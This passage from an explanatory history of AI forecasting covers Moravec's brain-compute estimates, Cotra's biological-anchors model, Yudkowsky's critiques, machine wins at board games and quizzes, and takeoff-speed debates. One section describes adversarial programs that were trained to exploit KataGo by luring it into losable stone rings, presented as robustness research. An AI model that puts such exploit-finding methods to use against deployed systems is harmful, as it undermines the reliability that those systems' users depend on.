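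Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, though. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing power, an efficiency of 1/300 would have seemed just as plausible. At most, the match rules out a brain weaker than 3 million MIPS, and only if Kasparov and Deep Blue needed the same computation to play equally well. There is no reason to assume this, because they played in very different ways. None of these checks would have caught a tenfold error in the retina estimate.

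Moravec had more direct evidence for his wider claim, that computing power determines how fast AI progresses. In thirty years of work on robot vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He also had an explanation for the failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines and more of them, so a typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS. The power available to AI programs then began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots started doing things they had never done before.

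The economist Robin Hanson replied that if hardware limited the pace of AI progress, funders should sack most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's simple model of this idea, a thousand researchers who start with 100 MIPS each, and whose computers double in power every year, reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. Ten researchers with the whole budget get there in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, which implies that hardware was not the only limit on progress.

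Hanson also questioned the choice of examples. Chess, image analysis and speech recognition had improved along with computers, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need fast machines. They worked instead on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge and faster machines might not help. Moravec answered that most human knowledge is unconscious and that using it takes enormous computing power and memory. He still thought that, in the conditions of the time, "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

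### Moravec's dates

The figure of 10^14 was Moravec's third estimate. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates and predicted dates changed from the early 1970s on, when he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even basic vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, shared the common view that hardware was not the obstacle, and joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

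| When | How Moravec estimated the brain's power | Operations a second | What he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain, compared with those in computer circuits | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors in about ten years, given a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | The same | 10^12 | A supercomputer in about 20 years, given as much effort as weapons laboratories received |
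| Mid-1980s | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | The retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

The hundredfold rise in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power did not cause most of the delay in his forecasts. Between the first two rows, the date moves from about 1984 to about 2000 while the estimate stays the same, because he had given up on an Apollo project for AI. By the 1980s he no longer expected even a supercomputer to be devoted to AI, and was waiting for computing on the scale of the brain to become cheap. In 1998 he argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do the work of one person when millions of people were available. The last tenfold increase in his estimate barely changed the date, because computers were also getting cheaper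 faster than he had expected.

When computing power grows exponentially, a large error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts such forecasts by relatively few years. If computing power doubles every *T* years, an estimate that is too low by a factor of *k* makes the date too early by *T* × log₂(*k*) years. With a doubling time of 18 months, a tenfold error shifts the date by about five years (1.5 × 3.3), and the ten-thousandfold gap between Sandberg's lowest and highest figures shifts it by about 20 years.

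The doubling time matters more. A program with 500 MIPS in 1998 needed between 17 and 18 doublings to reach 100 million MIPS. That would happen around 2016 if computers doubled in power every year, around 2024 if they doubled every 18 months, and around 2033 if they doubled every two years. Moravec reported that all three rates had held at some point since the Second World War.

In the late 1990s he forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, about a decade apart, which would repeat the evolution of vertebrates at roughly ten million times the speed. He did not expect human-like robots to appear as soon as the hardware was ready.

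| Due | Comparable animal | MIPS | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, but only as programmed |
| About 2020 | Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from success and failure |
| About 2030 | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse actions in a simulated world before trying them |
| About 2040 | Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly, and outdo people at everything |

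Hardware this fast became available about when predicted, if graphics chips count. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,599 graphics card that does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to Moravec's 10^14. The card reaches that speed only when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once, and a home computer's main processor is far slower.

Robots fell behind Moravec's forecast. Desktop computers had comfortably passed 5,000 MIPS by 2010, but people could buy only simpler robots such as the Roomba, not one that would dust, deliver parcels and take out the rubbish. Moravec's forecasts of methods were more accurate than his animal comparisons. Engineers now train walking robots by reward in simulated worlds, which combines features he had assigned to the mouse and monkey generations of robots.

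Moravec wrote in 1999 that evidence would count against his view of computing power as the main obstacle if robots still lacked some animal or human skills after they had enough power to match a whole brain. Housework may turn out to be one of these skills. But that much computing power has been cheap for only a few years, and his estimate covered only what is needed to run a trained mind. Learning can require far more.

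### Cotra adds the cost of learning

Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and then copy the result into every robot they sold. But he did not account for the computation used in training when he estimated his dates. By 2020, forecasters could no longer leave it out, because the leading AI systems were neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A network learns by processing huge numbers of examples in batches and adjusting its parameters after each one, which takes vastly more computation than answering a single question afterwards.

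In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that tried to account for training. It forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes the central question as how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when somebody will be able to afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* says the method treats computing power as a key bottleneck, which gives forecasters something measurable to track.

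In simplified form, the amount of computation needed for training is:

*C* = *F* × *H* × *N*

Here *F* is the computation the model does in a second of thinking, which Cotra based on the brain. *N* is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds the model has to think or act before it gets feedback on how well it did. With 10^16 operations a second, 10^13 examples and a horizon of one second, training takes 10^29 operations. A horizon of one day raises this to about 10^34. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23.

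To get a date, Cotra forecast how much developers would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount required. She used several values of *C*, called "biological anchors", which ranged from the computation a human brain does while growing up to the computation done by all animal brains in the history of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% of the total weight for the possibility that all of them were too low. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

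Cotra used animals to check her estimate of how much machine computation is equivalent to a brain's. She claimed that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. A more detailed comparison, done at Open Philanthropy in 2021, used an experiment in which bees flew through a small maze. Each bee saw a sample picture, such as a landscape or a star-shaped flower, and then had to choose the same kind of picture from four options by landing on it. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A vision model scored about 73% on a roughly similar test with five options. The bees used an estimated 2 × 10^10 operations per choice, and the model about 2 × 10^7.

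On these figures the machine was 1,000 times as efficient as the bee. Using that ratio in Cotra's model instead of her own would have moved its median date from about 2050 to about 2035. But engineers had built the vision model only for this kind of task, while a bee's brain also has to fly the bee and find its way home. Allowing for these wider abilities might reduce the ratio to about 20. The bees would also have seen the pictures as blurs of about 20 by 20 pixels. The comparison is therefore enough to rule out a billionfold difference in efficiency between brains and machines, at least in vision, but not to establish that they are equal.

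### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, thought that the whole method was a mistake. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, sets out his case as a dialogue in which he argues with invented versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. (The invented Moravec predicts human-level AI by about 2010, when supercomputers were due to reach 10^13 operations a second. The real one also wrote in 1988 that personal computers would match the brain in about 40 years.)

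Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems use computation differently, so the amount one needs cannot be inferred from the amount the other needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently, so nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks people accept the same argument about computation only because they know so little about how brains use it or how a future AI would.

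Yudkowsky says the arrival date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first but had no way to measure the other two. More knowledge reduces the hardware required, so available hardware must eventually meet the falling requirement, but a forecaster who can plot only one of them cannot say when. Yudkowsky adds that the forecasts always seem to follow a rule by the writer Charles Platt, that every AI forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was about 30 years away. Moravec's forecasts fit the rule less well, since his waiting times were about 10 years, then 20, then roughly 40, then 30.

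The invented Moravec replies, plausibly, that evolution has no foresight and still produced human intelligence with about 10^13 operations a second, so competent engineers should not need vastly more computing power. Yudkowsky answers that by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

His Open Philanthropy speaker points out that Cotra allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky thinks this treats discoveries as if they only reduced the computation a task needs. If that were true of the past, programmers with only the methods of 2006 could have written a program that played Go at professional level by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, which reached that level a decade later. He doubts that they could have done it with any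 affordable amount.

The speaker also suggests that Cotra's figure is at least an upper limit, since someone may find a method that needs less computation, but nobody will need one that uses more. This holds only if the method assumed in the figure would work, and Yudkowsky suspected that it would not. He expected a model with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving at about the level expected of GPT-4.

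Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, gave a different kind of answer in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that the computing power available to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He added that extra computing power helps researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments. Forecasters should consider labour and time too, he thought, but it was reasonable for computing power "to have pride of place". His argument supports using hardware trends whether or not the brain is a good guide to how much computing power AI needs.

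### What happened to the forecast after 2020

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the report with the several years of evidence available by 2026. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation. AI did improve mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and it improved fairly smoothly as they did. But most people in the field, including Cotra, came to think her median date was much too late. By 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040.

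Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, about 30% a year, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that efficiency had tripled every year. Progress is faster on hard problems, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements, and matching a 2012 program had become an easy problem.

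In Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update, useful computing power grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year once all the inputs are combined. Epoch's figures put the factor at 10.7. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance in dispute, takes 21 or 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right, but the 13-year shift confirmed an earlier warning by a blogger called Nostalgebraist that a model with so many parts could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers.

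Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. The quantity Cotra misjudged was knowledge, as he would have expected. He also thought her dates were too late, because either existing methods would work sooner than she supposed or researchers would find better ones long before 2050. Forecasters have since moved in his direction. But he had argued that new methods would make calculations like hers useless, and so far they have not. The most important new technique is letting a model reason at length before it answers, which Astral Codex Ten considers too small a change to count as the upheaval he had in mind. He also expected progress to stall at GPT-4, and the best models of 2026 are far beyond it. This counts only partly against him, because he was talking about GPT-3's design and the training methods of 2021, and companies have added to both.

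The brain contributed little to the forecast's success or failure. Astral Codex Ten notes that removing every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. At the growth rates just given, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would move the date by only one or two years. A forecaster who had picked a target of about the same size for a different reason would have done as well as Cotra.

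Brain size is a worse guide to what a machine with a given amount of computing power can do. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and does about two operations per parameter to produce each word fragment. At 20 fragments a second, this comes to about 7 million MIPS, slightly more than Moravec had allowed for a robot with a monkey's mind. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no monkey can do, but unlike a monkey, it could not see or climb.

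## 1979 to 2023: machines defeat the champions, game by game

A match between a program and a person ends in a score, which makes their abilities easier to compare than those of a robot and a housefly, for which nobody had an agreed test. In July 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, who had just become world champion at backgammon, by 7 points to 1. It was the first machine to beat a reigning world champion at a board game. Over the next forty years programs beat leading players at one game after another.

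| Date | Game | Program and opponent | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1979 | Backgammon | BKG 9.8 v. Luigi Villa, world champion | 7–1 | One short match |
| August 1994 | Draughts (checkers) | Chinook v. Marion Tinsley, world champion | Six draws | Tinsley fell ill and gave up the match and his title |
| May 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov, world champion | 3½–2½ | Six games, with IBM as both opponent and sponsor |
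| August 1997 | Othello | Logistello v. Takeshi Murakami, world champion | 6–0 | Six games |
| January 2011 | Jeopardy! (television quiz) | Watson v. Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, past champions | $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600 | Two games; Watson received the clues as text |
| March 2016 | Go | AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 | Five games |
| January 2017 | Poker (two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em) | Libratus v. four professionals | Libratus ahead by $1.77 million in play money | 120,000 hands, always one person against the program |
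| May 2017 | Go | AlphaGo v. Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | 3–0 | Three games |
| December 2018 | StarCraft II (video game of war) | AlphaStar v. Grzegorz Komincz, a leading professional | 5–0 | One map and one of the game's three races |
| 2019 | Poker (six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em) | Pluribus v. professionals | Pluribus ahead | 10,000 hands against five people at a time |

### How decisive the wins were

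Logistello's six straight wins were decisive, but several of the other results were less so than the headlines implied. Backgammon uses dice, and Berliner himself concluded that Villa had played better than the program but had worse rolls. Chinook never won a match against Tinsley. It lost to him in 1992, by four wins to two with 33 draws, and they had drawn all six games played in their 1994 match when he withdrew with what turned out to be cancer.

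Deep Blue's win over Kasparov was close, and the score alone is weak evidence that the machine was stronger. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, judged that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and he lost the last in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder. IBM had paid for the match, whereas a human challenger would have had to qualify by beating other grandmasters. Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that Deep Blue could compete with Kasparov but had not yet shown it could beat the other top players.

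The quiz scores depended partly on reaction time. Contestants must buzz in before they answer, and the buzzers don't work until the host has finished reading the clue. According to IT Jungle, Watson received each clue as a text message when the host began to read, because IBM thought the task was hard enough without speech recognition. Watson could not hear the other players either, and once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given. Jennings thought that Watson had been faster to the buzzer, and KUNC's *Who Is the New Overlord* (2011) reports that Watson's project head, David Ferrucci, agreed. Champions know the answers to most clues, so a small advantage in speed can be worth a lot of money. Even so, Jennings led the second game by $15,000 to $6,273 before Watson caught up, according to HPCwire's *Watson Goes Undefeated in Three Night Jeopardy Series* (2011).

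In poker, a lucky player can stay ahead for thousands of hands. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a 2015 contest in which professionals won more chips than a program called Claudico, but the result counted as a statistical tie. Claudico's successor, Libratus, won by a large enough margin over enough hands to rule out luck.

AlphaStar's opponents were strong professionals but not the best in the world. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. Komincz beat a version that had to move a camera too. By October 2019 a later version, playing under conditions closer to a person's, ranked above 99.8% of active players but was still weaker than the champions.

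### Deep Blue's search

Deep Blue chose its moves in much the same way as Samuel's checkers program, by looking ahead and scoring the positions it reached, and differed mainly in speed. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its designers, give much of the credit to a single chip that could do the searching and to running many of these chips at once. The machine had 30 linked computers with 16 chips each, or 480 chips. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives its speed as 200 million positions a second, although the average during the match was about 126 million. In three minutes it could usually look about six moves ahead for each side, and much further along lines full of checks and captures.

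The scores came from people. Slides on the chip from the Hot Chips conference describe a plan to build in every consideration found in chess books, then add others to address chess computers' known weaknesses. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked on the program full-time from August 1996, and the team gave it a large collection of grandmaster games to help with openings.

People easily misread this kind of play. In the second game, for example, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger" in the choice and suggested that a person might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat gave a simpler explanation, that Deep Blue had searched for about 15 minutes instead of its usual three and found that its first choice would give Kasparov good play in return for the lost material. Deep Blue also did not find the drawing line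 that Kasparov missed at the end of the game, because it lay a few moves beyond the range of the search.

Deep Blue's design would not have transferred to another game. It had circuits for generating chess moves and numbers for scoring chess positions, so the team would have had to design another chip for it to play draughts.

### Watson's candidate answers

Watson seems a better candidate for general ability, because Jeopardy! clues can be about almost anything. Ferrucci (2013) describes almost four years of intensive work by his team before the match. Their program produced many possible answers and estimated how likely each was to be right, rather than reasoning its way to an answer as a person might.

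Watson first analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer was needed. It then searched its stored texts, which included encyclopedias and news articles, and collected about 200 candidate answers. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, it discarded the weaker ones using quick, simple scoring methods. It then looked for evidence supporting each remaining candidate and scored that evidence in many ways, such as whether the dates matched or whether a passage used the same words as the clue. IBM (2010) counted more than 100 of these scoring methods. Watson combined the results into a single confidence figure for each candidate, using weights learned from old clues with known answers, and pressed the buzzer only if the best candidate's figure passed a threshold.

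This worked very well on average, but some of the mistakes were unlike a person's. One clue in the category "US Cities" described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* explains that the question marks indicated very low confidence. A human contestant who knew as much about airports as Watson would probably not have chosen a Canadian city. But Watson had learned from old games that category titles are an unreliable guide, so it gave this one little weight.

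The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that IBM hoped to sell the technology to hospitals and call centres. In the best-known attempt, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors, and shelved it without using it to treat patients. Jeopardy! clues have short, definite answers, and IBM had thousands of old clues for Watson to learn from. Decisions about cancer treatment often lack both clear answers and a similar supply of past examples. Winning the quiz would not prepare a person to make those decisions either.

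### AlphaGo's networks

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Deep Blue's method does not suit Go. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking ahead soon becomes impossible. A formula for scoring positions is also very hard to write, because the stones are all alike and their value depends on the whole board.

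AlphaGo, which the AI company DeepMind built, learned to score positions instead. DeepMind trained one neural network, the policy network, to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players. This network then played against earlier versions of itself, and its parameters were adjusted so that it won more often. A second network, the value network, learned from such games to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position. AlphaGo used the policy network to pick which moves to consider and the value network to help judge the positions that followed.

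AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, a way of looking ahead that spends most of its time on the promising lines. In the simplified form that later versions used, the search picks the move *a* with the highest value of:

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q* is the average estimated result of the lines that begin with the move, *P* is the probability the policy network gave it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of tries for all moves together, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and there have been 100 tries. A move with a *Q* of 0.55, a *P* of 0.4 and 60 tries scores 0.62. Another move with a *Q* of 0.50, a *P* of 0.1 and 5 tries scores 0.67, so the search tries that one next. As the tries add up, the second term shrinks and *Q* matters more. At the end the program plays the move it has tried most often.

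In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, starting with random play and improving only by playing against itself. It adjusted its policy network to predict the moves selected by each search, and its value estimates to predict the winner of each game. The better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

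### What AlphaZero generalised

Later that year DeepMind applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and called the result AlphaZero. DeepMind gave it no information about chess except the rules. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

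DeepMind had made a single procedure work for three games, which neither Deep Blue's designers nor Watson's had done. But each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, so the network that had learned chess could not play Go, and learning one game did not help with the next. A good chess player, by contrast, picks up shogi faster than someone new to both games, because some of the skill carries over.

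The procedure also relied on features that these games share. Both players can see the whole position, the rules define exactly what each move does, and every game ends in a clear result. The program could easily play tens of millions of games and learn from each one. DeepMind's MuZero, described in 2019, learned without being given the rules, but it still needed huge numbers of attempts and a score. Running a company or raising a child offers nothing similar. AlphaZero was good evidence that machines would soon master similar games, but much weaker evidence about work that cannot be repeated millions of times.

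### Expectations about Go

After Deep Blue's win, people often named Go as the game in which humans would keep beating computers. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player, told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at it. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level within ten years. He was right about the timing, but he expected the machine to win by brute-force search like Deep Blue's.

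Forecasts made just before the event were too cautious. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a win without a handicap was perhaps ten years away, though he said he did not like making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been gaining about one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year, and calculated that at this rate they might beat the champion in about a decade. They did so in two or three years. Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He had seen AlphaGo's October 2015 wins over the European champion, Fan Hui, but the program had improved a great deal in the five months since.

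Simon and Newell's chess forecast had been thirty years too early, so later forecasters had no consistent bias to correct. Bostrom's calculation was reasonable for programs that kept improving in the same way. AlphaGo broke the trend because DeepMind added deep neural networks and much more hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

The surprise led some people to expect human-level AI sooner. In early 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue or self-driving cars, was a sign that little time might remain, largely because its methods were general. In a 2017 reply to a similar argument, Hanson wrote that a simple system could master Go because Go is a simple kind of task, and that matching people at every kind of task would need many different tools. Others pointed out that the jump looked much less abrupt after accounting for the extra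 hardware.

It is hard to say how far the match moved forecasts overall, because few people had published a date for human-level AI both before and after it. The result did show that neural networks could learn a kind of judgement that experts had been unable to put into rules, so forecasts that treated intuition as a lasting obstacle needed to change. It did not show how many other human abilities such networks would learn, or when.

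### Losing to a weak player

In the one game that Lee won in 2016, he made an unexpected move in the middle of the board and AlphaGo replied with a series of bad moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described a far more reliable way to beat Go programs. It studied KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, which had learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero had.

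Researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, used that copy's network to predict its moves, and learned from the results. It started against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained another attacker.

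The second attacker found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. KataGo is already much stronger than any person when it examines 4,096 positions a move, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions a move, which would take a good home computer over an hour per move. Against other opponents the attacker was a poor player and lost even to amateurs.

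One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

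KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo, so no three ratings can place every winner above the loser. A rating above the human range summarises how a program does against opponents who play normally, but provides little information about its worst games.

Repairs have only partly helped. KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its practice games, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired program, which searched 4,096 positions a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two further repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

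In one repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version beat every earlier attacker but lost 42% of its games to the newest one, even when it searched 65,536 positions a move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo searched little but only 4% when it searched more. Tseng and colleagues also trained a program with a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness, but a new attacker beat it in 78% of games.

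KataGo's developer commented under *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the same work, that even attacks with different names targeted rings of stones. The programs had learned to handle the examples they had seen, but not rings in general.

The contest was somewhat unfair, because the attackers could practise for as long as they liked against an opponent that couldn't learn between games. Nobody has ever tested a human champion that way, and a patient enough opponent might find human habits that lose games too. But a person who loses a ring of stones can see afterwards what went wrong, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, whereas KataGo kept losing to variations of the attack after training on a great many examples.

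Ruling out such failures would take a proof like the one for draughts. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and a program that follows the proof cannot lose to any strategy, however strange. For Go, *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reports computer proofs for many boards of up to 30 points, but a full board has 361.

### Winning without the human skill

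Under normal play, KataGo wins at Go far more often than any person, but this does not show that it has every skill people use to win. It seems to lack the basic skill of noticing that a ring of stones is in danger.

In poker, too, experts predicted what a program would need to win. Many researchers shared the popular view that reading opponents is central to the game. After a professional beat the University of Alberta's program PsOpti by exploiting its failure to adapt to him, its developers wrote that "opponent modeling will almost certainly be necessary" to surpass all human players. Libratus won in 2017 without opponent modeling. Its basic method was to play a huge number of hands against itself and record, for each decision, how much better it would have done with a different action. It then chose the better actions more often. In a two-player game, this process moves towards a strategy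 that no opponent can beat in the long run. Bluffing was part of that strategy, so Libratus could bluff without reading its opponent.

People need to read their opponents to win at poker, and the developers wrongly assumed that a machine would need to as well. A machine that beats the champions will probably keep winning at that game under similar conditions, but, as with Samuel's checkers program, the win is little evidence that it has the champions' other abilities. A person who could beat the best poker players in the world would probably be good at telling when a business partner was lying, but Libratus's victory is no reason to think Libratus would be.

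## 2008 to 2026: how wide the human range is and how fast machines cross it

Chess programs played about as well as human beginners in the late 1950s, but none beat a world champion in a match until about forty years later. Some forecasters expect general intelligence to be different, with a machine surpassing the most able people soon after it matches the least able, perhaps within days. Others expect this to take years or decades. They disagree largely about how wide the range of human ability is compared with the distance machines must cover to reach it.

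### Yudkowsky's diagram

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two pictures of intelligence. The first is a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Albert Einstein at the other, which is roughly how intelligence looks in everyday life. The second line starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, and it continues far beyond them. Bostrom used a similar picture in *Superintelligence* in 2014, which brought it to many more readers.

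Distance on the second line stands for difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky supposes that only minor genetic "engine tweaks" separate them. He thinks there is plenty of room to the right of Einstein because evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over the meat. He compares doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello. Even multiplying two three-digit numbers takes a person's full concentration.

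The forecast that people draw from the diagram has four steps:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. So it takes little engineering to turn a machine as able as the least able person into one as able as Einstein.
3. AI developers will not slow down when they reach the human range.
4. So AI will spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it quickly.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, published on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines that AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. A forecaster who spaces these levels evenly would expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's spacing, AI might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

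Some people dispute the spacing in Yudkowsky's diagram. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice also have the brain parts on Yudkowsky's list, which would put a mouse close to Einstein too. Two brains can therefore have much the same parts and very different abilities, so the second step of the argument needs more support than a list of parts.

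### The chimpanzee argument

Yudkowsky also expects sudden gains because of how humans evolved. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the increase in neurons from chimpanzees to humans at about fourfold, similar to the increase from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees. The earlier increase made little difference to the world, but the later one led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI is similar, developers could enlarge their systems many times with modest results before one more enlargement produced enormous gains.

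In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds that improvements did not seem to get harder as evolution went on. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known critic of the argument. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expects progress to be more continuous because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. He replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving offspring, which depended on skills other than science, technology or passing on culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for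 millions of years. AI developers constantly select for usefulness and will adopt such changes as they find them, so usefulness should grow more smoothly.

Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the company finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had cared about profit from the start would not have had such a jump.

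The strength of this reply depends on two questions that Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asks in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. One is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gives a 50% chance. They might not have, because culture may be of little use until a species is already good at copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first error comes, on average, at learner number 1 / (1 − *p*), which is the 10th learner at 90% accuracy and the 20th at 95%. Because a small gain in accuracy can double how long a skill survives, the ability to accumulate culture might have jumped sharply even if evolution had been selecting for it all along.

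Ngo gives only a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers also choose a training task and leave the details to an automatic process, so they may train for whatever is easy to measure and get other abilities by accident, much as happened in evolution.

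Yudkowsky grants that AI developers aim at general ability more directly than evolution did, and that this should affect how AI progresses at least somewhat. But he points out that brains selected for chipping flint and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He sees no reason to assume that a machine with most of this generality must come first and have only a fraction of the effect.

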